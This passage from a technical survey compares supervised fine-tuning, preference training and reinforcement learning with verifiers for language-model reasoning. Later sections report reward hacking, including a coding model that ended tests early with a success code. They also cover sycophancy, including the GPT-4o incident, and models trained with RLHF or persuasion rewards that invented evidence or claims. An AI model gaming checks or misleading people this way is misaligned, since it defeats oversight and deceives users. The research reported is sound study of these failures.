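This method matched the results of SFT on eight times as much data. That figure includes the problems and the solutions from stronger models, but not the computation for the restarts. Setlur and colleagues also proved that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning weighted by these advantages if the two solutions in each pair share their opening steps and differ in the next one. Their practical method only approximates this, because it compares a whole correct solution with part of an incorrect one.

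The method's benefit also depends on the starting model. In a small path-finding task, it worked well from an SFT model whose training was stopped early but gave no benefit from one that had memorised its training data. The second model nearly always solved those problems, so the estimates could not show which step it had not properly learned.

Choosing the incorrect solutions carefully can also help. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 76.2% on MATH. Training on randomly paired solutions lowered the score to 75.3%, while training on pairs chosen for informative mistakes raised it to 77.7%. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that near misses were especially useful, and that during one critical phase of training an extra wrong example could improve accuracy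 ten times as much as an extra correct one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### Learning only from mistakes

A model can improve even without a reward for correct answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split reinforcement learning on mathematics problems into two parts, one that makes correct answers more likely and one that makes incorrect answers less likely. They trained Qwen models with each part alone.

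Rewarding correct answers improved a 7-billion-parameter model's first attempt but made its attempts more alike. With more than eight tries at a problem, it was less likely than the original model to get at least one right. Penalising mistakes improved the first attempt by a similar amount and kept most of the variety in the model's attempts. With up to 256 tries, the model trained this way did at least about as well as the original.

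Zhu and colleagues traced this to what happens to individual tokens. Suppose the model writes token $y$ in a wrong answer. If $\pi_v$ is the probability of token $v$ at that point, the penalty changes the raw scores in proportion to

$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} -\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y,\\ \pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When a wrong answer is penalized, the alternatives that were already likely gain the most probability. Suppose a model gives 60% to "6", which is wrong, 30% to "7", which is right, and 10% to "2". After one penalty of unit size, the probabilities are about 50%, 38% and 11%. Most of the lost probability has gone to the right answer, although nothing identified it as right.

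As with DPO, the shift helps only if the model's other likely answers are good. But here the model keeps generating new answers, so if a different wrong answer becomes the most likely, later penalties can make it less likely too.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of training on only correct or only incorrect answers depends on the starting model. Using both worked better than using either alone for all three models tested. One model eventually produced garbled text when trained only on penalties for incorrect answers, and began guessing answers without working them out when trained only on rewards for correct ones. Another model, which had already learned to reason from a different model's demonstrations, got worse with either signal alone.

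### Wrong answers as demonstrations

Later experiments with long reasoning traces suggest that SFT on incorrect solutions can help, although Setlur and colleagues had ruled it out on the grounds that it would encourage more errors. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 traces that all ended in wrong answers. The resulting model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by about 32 points on a 2024 competition mathematics test, although training on traces with right answers worked 5–10% better. The wrong traces often included useful steps, such as checking a result and trying another approach.

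In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) even found an advantage in training on wrong answers for tasks unlike the training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a stronger model's mathematics solutions. The table gives average scores.

| Training solutions | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 |
| Right answers only | 53.5 | 51.4 |
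| Wrong answers only | 53.5 | 66.2 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 |

Tian and colleagues think the wrong solutions were more varied, which made the model less likely to learn narrow shortcuts. But some of those solutions may have been correct. When a language model sorted the errors in the mathematics data, it put 71% of them in a category called "evaluation system", a name that suggests problems with the marking.

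Neither experiment used comparisons, so neither directly supports preference training. But both show that a correct final answer is a crude test of whether a demonstration is worth copying, so signals based on more than the answer could still be useful.

### Correct programs and better programs

Yin and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2021 contrast in models that write the answers. They trained six coding models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on several goals. A program can measure all of these goals, so differences between the goals can't be due to whether a machine can check the answers. They predicted that SFT would be enough for correctness, and that adding DPO after SFT would help with qualities that have no known best value, such as speed.

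Each model had five attempts at each of 500 problems. The table counts the models for which each kind of training solved more problems.

| The program had to be | SFT alone | SFT, then DPO | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct and more efficient than a baseline | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct and simpler than a baseline | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and shorter than a baseline | 2 | 4 | 0 |

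The first row supports the prediction, but the others support it only weakly. In its four wins for efficiency, DPO led by one or two problems out of 500. The pattern is clearer among programs that passed their tests, where adding DPO raised the share that beat the efficiency baseline in five of the six models and the share that beat the length baseline in all six. DPO therefore tended to improve the efficiency and length of correct programs, but it made some models less likely to write a correct program.

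Yin and colleagues' result for correctness may differ from Pang and colleagues' result for mathematics because of the data. Yin and colleagues' solutions came from people and larger models, so the rejected programs did not necessarily contain mistakes that the trained model would make. Pang and colleagues used the model's own mistakes and added an SFT term that protected the correct solutions.

With more recent models, training with either method may add fewer problems to those the model can already solve. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on logic problems with machine-checkable reasoning. With 4 billion parameters, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the SFT version solved another 8. DPO mainly improved reliability. With 27 billion parameters, it raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage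 points but solved only seven problems that the SFT version never solved.

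## If a program can check the answers, are demonstrations or preferences still needed?

Most of the mathematics experiments above used an answer key to sort solutions into training data. RLVR uses a verifier more directly, to score every new answer the policy writes. This removes a large source of error. A reward model estimates quality from comparisons on which people agree about three times in four, while a unit test normally gives the same result each time it runs. But unlike a demonstration, a verifier doesn't show the policy a good answer, so the policy has to find one by trial and error and learns little until it does.

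### How rare success stalls learning

Many developers run RLVR with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one problem, and the verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$. GRPO then measures how far each answer stands above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

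Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 1 answer in a group of 16 is correct, its value is 3.9 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every value is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. The same happens if all 16 are right. For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

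$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 2 | Over 99.9% |
| 99 in 100 | 15% |

At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the policy must generate about 625 groups, or 10,000 answers, to get one group with any signal. Correct long solutions can easily be this rare. If a solution has ten steps and the policy gets each one right 40% of the time, the whole solution is right about once in 10,000 attempts. If a few demonstrations raised its success rate on each step to 80%, the whole solution would be right 11% of the time, and 84% of groups would have some signal.

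The training objective itself does not cause this problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Under the KL-regularised objective from the first section, the best policy succeeds with probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

$p^*$ is 69% when $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $\beta = 0.1$. So a good policy exists, but the learner gets no guidance toward it until it happens to produce a correct answer. If $p$ is zero, $p^*$ is also zero.

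In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an account of RLVR on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) recommends getting SFT right first, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero. DPO needed some demonstrations first for a similar reason.

Even when RLVR works, it may mostly make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. According to the research summary in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), RLVR improves accuracy on a single attempt, but the original model does as well or better when both can make many attempts. Some models also improve when the rewards are random, although this seems to depend on the model family. An experiment therefore needs a comparison with random rewards to show that the verifier's marks caused an improvement.

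### Copying and checking as answers get longer

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) asked in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* whether copying demonstrations or checking answers makes better use of long reasoning. In their theory, a model has a budget of $H$ tokens per problem. It earns nothing until it reaches the correct answer, then one point for every remaining token. A model that reaches the answer after 300 of 1,000 tokens therefore earns about 700 points.

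A *verifier-free* method learns from $n$ correct solutions by an expert and never sees a reward. A *verifier-based* method learns from $n$ of the base model's own attempts, each with its score, and never sees an expert. It uses the scores to train a model that predicts the reward on new problems, then trains the policy against those predictions. Setlur and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every verifier-free method falls short of the expert by at least the order of

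$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{n}},$$

while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most the order of

$$\frac{H}{n}.$$

If the number of examples grows in proportion to $H$, the first shortfall grows as $\sqrt H$ and the second stays constant. With 10,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, the shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point, ignoring constants.

The difference arises because experts reach the answer in many ways, some directly and others after trying wrong approaches. A model that copies them has to learn the whole range of solutions, including the wasteful ones, while a model that learns from scores needs to find only solutions that score well. The result is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theorem, in which task length stops mattering only if the total reward stays bounded. Here the largest reward grows with $H$ and the expert varies its solutions, so cloning's error shrinks only as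 $1/\sqrt n$.

The advantage of checking depends on the base model. Its solutions to a given problem must vary widely in how soon they reach the answer, which Setlur and colleagues call *heterogeneity*. If they hardly vary, the expert is easy to copy. Some of the base model's attempts must also be clearly better than its average, a condition called *anti-concentration*. For some constant $c$ above zero, every problem must satisfy

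$$\Pr\big[r \ge \bar r + \sigma\sqrt{\kappa}\,\big] \ge c,$$

where $r$ is an attempt's reward, $\bar r$ is the base model's average reward, $\sigma$ measures how much its solutions vary, and $\kappa$ measures how far the expert differs from the base model. The verifier-based bound is proportional to $1/c$, so it doubles if such attempts are half as common. A model that never succeeds has none, so the theorem does not solve the problem of rare success.

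The $\sqrt H$ gap is also smaller than it sounds, because it is measured in points out of a possible total of about $H$. In the example with 10,000 tokens, the difference is about 1% of the largest possible reward, and this percentage falls as tokens and examples increase together.

The researchers tested the theory on MATH with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. For the verifier-free method, they joined several wrong attempts and a correct one into a single long demonstration, then used SFT. For the verifier-based method, they sampled many answers and had a trained verifier pick one. With 16,384 training examples, the verifier-based method needed about an eighth as many tokens as SFT. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, it needed about a sixth as much training data.

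This test involved no reinforcement learning, so it shows the value of checking answers at the time of use more directly than the value of training on rewards. A smaller experiment trained GPT-2 XL with reinforcement learning, and the gap again widened as answers got longer. In both experiments, SFT performed better when solutions varied little. About a quarter of the Llama model's correct solutions on MATH exceeded its average by the required margin, which suggests that ordinary models can meet the condition.

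### Demonstrations without dead ends

Demonstrations can also fail because they are too good. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) study a model that searches a map for a target. A path leads to a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ links and ends at a different place, and each link offers $L$ parallel routes between two points. The model does not use the target when it chooses a branch, so it often reaches a dead end and has to go back.

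The SFT model trains only on shortest paths, which never include a retreat. When it backs out of a dead end, it repeatedly reaches a point where one route leads back to the fork and $L$ routes lead forward again. Its training didn't cover this choice, so it picks a route at random. If it turns forward, it continues forward as it was trained to and reaches the dead end again. The RLVR model gets a reward for reaching the target and a small penalty for each step, so it learns to keep going back until it reaches the fork.

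Wei and Kim proved that the expected time to reach the target is of order $WK$ for the RLVR model and $WL^K$ for the SFT model, where $W$ is the number of branches, $K$ the number of links and $L$ the number of routes per link. With three branches, ten links and five routes per link, these are 30 and about 29 million, ignoring constants.

They also proved that SFT on the RLVR model's own paths teaches a new model to retreat just as efficiently. Copying therefore works in this example once the demonstrations include mistakes and recoveries, which were also missing from the demonstrations of the kart driver who never left the track. The model in the proof is only a table of probabilities for the next move, whereas language models can apply what they learn in one situation to another, so the enormous gap in the proof doesn't predict how large the gap would be for them.

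### Copying models that learned by checking

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 models directly compares search and copying. R1-Zero, a large model trained with RLVR and no demonstrations of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a competition mathematics test. But its answers were often hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek started R1's training with a few thousand demonstrations.

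DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from its R1 training, without further reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on the same test, compared with 47.0% when RLVR was applied directly to the base model. Training on the traces was clearly better for the smaller model, but the traces existed only because a larger model had already found the solutions through reinforcement learning.

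Two projects soon showed that far fewer traces could be enough. *s1* fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini, and *LIMO* used about 800 carefully chosen solutions. Both models scored around 57% on the AIME, though the test has only 30 questions, so each is worth over three percentage points. The result resembles *LIMA*'s finding for chat. Qwen probably already had most of the knowledge, and the traces taught it to use that knowledge in longer reasoning.

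Training on a small set of traces does not necessarily make a model reason efficiently. Setlur and colleagues compared the *s1* model with a simpler method, giving each the same number of tokens per problem. The simpler method, which sampled many short answers and had a trained verifier choose one, did better on MATH and AIME problems.

### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

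Copied traces might help on familiar problems but not on new ones. According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), a 2025 study by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. They concluded that SFT tends to memorise its training data, while reinforcement learning generalises. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The researchers changed the values of the face cards for the test, so a model that had only learned to copy the old sums would fail.

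*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for observations. Both methods used the same training problems and answer format. GRPO beat SFT on all 11 held-out tasks for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and on 9 of them for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. However, many of the original examples lacked full reasoning, so the SFT model copied synthetic explanations, which would put it at a disadvantage if they were poor.

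Critics argue that such experiments often give SFT unsuitable data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent memorisation to prompts that never change during training. If every training prompt gives the same rule, the model can ignore the rule and still reproduce the answers. With varied prompts and reasoning traces in the training data, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tests.

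SFT also usually trains on far fewer solutions than RLVR. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning. RLVR raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. During RLVR, the model made eight attempts at each problem, whereas SFT normally uses one correct solution. The researchers therefore added solutions to the SFT data until the amounts matched.

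| What SFT received | Training solutions | Result on other kinds of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | About 15,000 | Behind RLVR |
| As many correct solutions as RLVR found | About 39,000 | Slightly behind |
| As many solutions as RLVR attempted, right and wrong | About 138,000 | About equal |
| The same number, from a good mixture of two models | About 138,000 | Ahead |

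Larger datasets included more of the unusual methods for solving a problem, and Hou and colleagues think these methods transferred to other subjects. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that SFT's poor generalisation may result from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit.

These results show that SFT can generalise, but not that a developer can do without a verifier. SFT worked well here partly because verification had helped produce good solutions to imitate. In the best mixture, 90% of the solutions came from the model already trained with RLVR, and an answer key determined which solutions were correct.

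Some of the gap may come from answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions usually have ten options, the RLVR model scored 45.7%, and the SFT model trained on one solution per problem from a larger Qwen model scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model probably gave many answers in a form that the scoring program could not read.

### Two direct comparisons with opposite winners

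Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a large advantage for demonstrations. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs from configuration files and logs, and a program checked each part of the answer and gave partial credit. In a pilot, one pass through 1,200 demonstrations raised the score from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO left it at 0.314.

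They then ran both methods for longer and tried GRPO after SFT. The second test set used new wordings and variants of the problems.

| Training | Hard problems | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO, 60 steps | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

GRPO added almost nothing after SFT, though there was room to improve. On the hard problems that the SFT model had not mastered, its three test answers received identical scores in 95 of 160 cases. Sagtani and Garg suggest that the model was making the same mistake every time. GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group of answers, so it can learn little from consistent mistakes. A demonstration of the right answer could still correct them.

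The experiment favoured SFT in other ways. The program that generated the problems also wrote the demonstrations, so the demonstrations were perfect. GRPO training used a low learning rate and only 7,680 attempts over 60 steps, about an eighteenth of the number of attempts in Hou and colleagues' experiment. The result shows what good demonstrations can achieve on a small training budget, but the experiment didn't test how much RLVR could achieve with more training.

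Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to follow precise instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points. One version learned by copying answers from a 120-billion-parameter model. Another used reinforcement learning, with a 20-billion-parameter model checking its answers against a list of requirements. They also ran reinforcement learning with a program that checked the rules exactly. None of the training prompts involved mathematics, so the last two columns show whether the model kept an existing skill.

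| Training | Following instructions (IFEval) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 87.6% | 35.7% |
| SFT on the 120B model's answers | 81.9% | 83.6% | 31.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 20B model as checker | 84.2% | 89.6% | 39.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, program as checker | 88.9% | 87.8% | 36.8% |

SFT improved instruction following but hurt performance in mathematics, while reinforcement learning improved instruction following without that harm. Dash and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning does not force a model to match another model's outputs, so it can leave unrelated skills unchanged. A KL penalty cannot explain the difference, because the runs did not use one. But the comparison did not include SFT with a penalty for drifting, which had prevented most of the forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

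The Cohere model already followed most instructions, so its attempts often included good answers to reinforce. The diagnosis model could rarely produce a full answer by itself, and demonstrations showed it what to write. The demonstrations differed in quality too. The problem generator's perfect answers contain information that the diagnosis model lacks, while another model's answers to formatting requests also bring a new style that the Cohere model doesn't need.

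### When the check is wrong

A faulty verifier can be worse than a noisy labeller because it makes the same mistake every time, and the policy learns to exploit it. Suppose 1% of a policy's programs are correct and 5% are wrong but pass the tests. A reward of 1 for passing multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. With $\beta = 0.1$, about 83% of the programs written by the best policy under this reward are wrong but pass, and 17% are correct.

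In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model being trained to write code learned to end the test program early with an exit code that signalled success, so the remaining tests never ran. It also learned to trigger an error that made the testing software skip tests. Both methods let incorrect programs earn the full reward.

Sometimes the prompt reveals the answer. In an early version of Sagtani and Garg's benchmark, extra information in the prompt revealed the faults. A simple rule that looked for keywords scored a perfect 1.000 on that version and 0.296 after the researchers removed the extra information. A model trained on the early version could have gotten a perfect score without learning to diagnose faults.

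A check can also work as its designer intended and still accept an answer that doesn't meet the request. Dash and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for two science fiction books with their authors, followed by the words "Happy Reading!" The program checks only that the answer has two items and ends with the right phrase, so a list of two cookbooks ending with that phrase would pass.

Learned checkers also have faults. When Dash and colleagues let the model grade its own answers without safeguards, it graded too leniently, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% while its reward rose. Verma reports another run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Developers therefore need a separate test that does not share the reward's weaknesses, even when the reward comes from a program.

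### What demonstrations and preferences still add

Demonstrations make success common enough to reinforce, but they can also be useful later in training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on training a model with 1 billion parameters, describes inserting short rounds of SFT between stretches of reinforcement learning, because long stretches became unstable at the high learning rate the developers used. The SFT rounds added new information and made it more likely that at least one of several attempts would succeed, but they could also disturb what the model had learned from rewards. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after each round helped keep the gains from both methods.

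Demonstrations also shape how an answer reads, which a check of the final result does not measure. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that R1-Zero had severe problems with style and safety compared with R1, whose training began with a small amount of SFT.

Preferences can distinguish between answers that all pass the check, such as two correct explanations when only one is easy for a beginner to follow. Liu, Shi and Sun list politeness, tone and creativity among the qualities that are hard to capture with a single correct response. In the final stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used both rules to check mathematics, code and logic, and reward models based on human preferences to make general answers helpful and harmless.

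DeepSeek has since changed this recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, using SFT and then GRPO for each. Rules and test cases provided the reward where answers were easy to check. For other tasks, a language model judged answers against written criteria, which replaced the usual reward model and needed only a small amount of human annotation.

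To combine more than ten specialists into one model, DeepSeek replaced a final round of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, using the specialists as teachers. The combined model minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. DeepSeek's developers therefore use imitation both before and after reinforcement learning. SFT gives each specialist a starting point, rewards improve it, and distillation passes the result to the final model without making that model repeat the search.

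## What works when nobody can reliably check the answer?

Some tasks that no program can check are still easy for people to judge. Someone who has read the beach post can tell within a minute which of two summaries is clearer and whether either invents a detail. People judge tone, short summaries and much everyday writing well enough to guide training, so preferences are the natural signal to use.

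Long research reports and expert advice are harder to check. A reader who prefers one of two forty-page reports has probably not opened the sources they cite, and a patient asks a medical question because they don't know the answer. A reward model can still learn to predict what these people prefer, but their preferences may depend mostly on how an answer sounds, and training will then improve how answers sound. The preference labels can be untrustworthy even when a question has a definite right answer, as some of these do.

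### Different rewards for different tasks

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a training pipeline that combines program checks with preferences. Training the 196-billion-parameter model starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 871,000 examples. Reinforcement learning then uses a different reward source for each kind of task.

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, code and precise instructions | Rule-based checks |
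| Science and mathematics | A model that checks the answer |
| Open-ended requests | A model that compares the answer with a fixed reference answer |
| Research reports | A model that applies a written list of criteria |

For open-ended requests, the judge model reasons about the two answers and then outputs its confidence that the new one is better. StepFun converts this confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate and uses it as the reward. StepFun trained the judge on preference pairs, with a loss like that of an ordinary reward model.

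StepFun also added several safeguards, because a policy could otherwise earn a higher reward through length or false confidence. The judge's confidence score includes a penalty for length, and an answer with invented citations or overconfident claims earns no reward. While the judge is in training, another model lowers the judge's reward if it picks the right answer for bad reasons. In a test of 200 training steps, this last safeguard raised results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

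The list of criteria for research reports, called a *rubric*, replaces one difficult judgement with several easier ones, such as whether a report gives the size of each clinical trial it cites. StepFun's judge marks each report as satisfying the criteria fully, partially or not at all. The partial mark often didn't match experts' preferences, so StepFun converts the marks to a pass or fail.

A rubric can't reward a quality that nobody listed, and the judge must still apply the rubric correctly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that reasoned before deciding performed strongly when evaluated by a more capable "gold-standard" judge. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason did not, even when the gold-standard judge wrote the rubrics.

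### How far can training follow an imperfect score?

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen summaries get worse as training pushed harder against a reward model, a problem called *overoptimisation*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the results.

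True quality rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, one for picking the best of $n$ answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of }n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ sampling and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

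For the best of $n$ answers, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the formula can be used to calculate how generating more answers changes the true score. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, choosing from 100 answers gives a true score of 1.18. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, then falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with 60,000.

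Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger policies started out better and gained less than smaller ones, but peaked at about the same distance from their starting point. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

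Random labelling errors reduce the benefit of optimisation but don't easily explain why quality falls. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then have a true quality only 1 point above average, on average, but a higher score still usually means a better answer. For quality to fall, the noise must behave differently or the reward model must have some other fault. Collecting more labels can average out random errors, but not mistakes that most labellers share.

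The gold model was a substitute for people, so the exact curves may not apply to human judgements. The pattern also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the number of comparisons, so developers can't use their formulas to work out how many labels would make a given amount of training safe.

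### When agreement earns a higher reward

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training increases it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the answers that agree, and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the user. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy agrees with probability

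$$p^* = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction, and the model starts by agreeing 20% of the time. It ends up agreeing 40% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 97% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A model with strong factual knowledge that starts at 1% rises to only 2.7% at $\beta = 0.5$, but reaches 60% at $\beta = 0.1$.

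The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives agreement a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement are positive. The average can be negative even when people usually prefer agreement, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement. Suppose labellers choose agreement 60% of the time in nine such pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. The average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction on average.

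The researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward model scores higher, which on most of these prompts was correcting the user.

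Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to training that prevents an increase in agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward for agreeing answers whenever the penalty is positive. In the example above, the penalty is 0.5 and the model still agrees 20% of the time. But the method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

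They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. Ordinary users who give feedback are judging answers to their own prompts. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

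According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update combined several changes, including ones to memory, the incident does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

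OpenAI released the update after it did well on standard evaluations and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the users' reactions, which could not reveal a fault that users liked.

### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

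Models can win approval for wrong answers in ways other than agreeing with the user. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to argue persuasively for wrong answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare approval with accuracy.

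Evaluators approved the question-answering model's outputs 6 to 9 percentage points more often after RLHF, and the programming model's 14 points more often, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another that was trained on general chat preferences. The models had learned to invent or select evidence that supported their answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests despite being wrong.

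Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they describe in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The question-answering reward models never received the passage, so they could reward arguments only for being plausible. The policy received such a short extract that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from it. In the programming task, the set-up truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

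They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they kept the newer model but withheld and shortened the passages as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance, but again did not fall as reward rose. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

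The original result is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general. It shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the full text that the questions are about. One of the original researchers defended this setup as realistic because human judges often lack the full text too. That defence is weak for questions about a short story, since a developer could give both models the story. It is stronger for a research report, because the people or models judging the report may be unable to check everything it relies on.

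Rewarding persuasion directly has a clearer effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Qwen models earned reward only for changing another party's beliefs. Against a stubborn opponent, the average change in belief that an 8-billion-parameter model produced rose from 0.37 to 0.86. After just 100 training steps, invented claims had risen from about one per game to more than six. The models also invented more claims in games about nutrition and showing houses, which were not part of their training. This is an extreme case, because developers of assistants don't usually reward persuasion alone.

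### When another model is the judge

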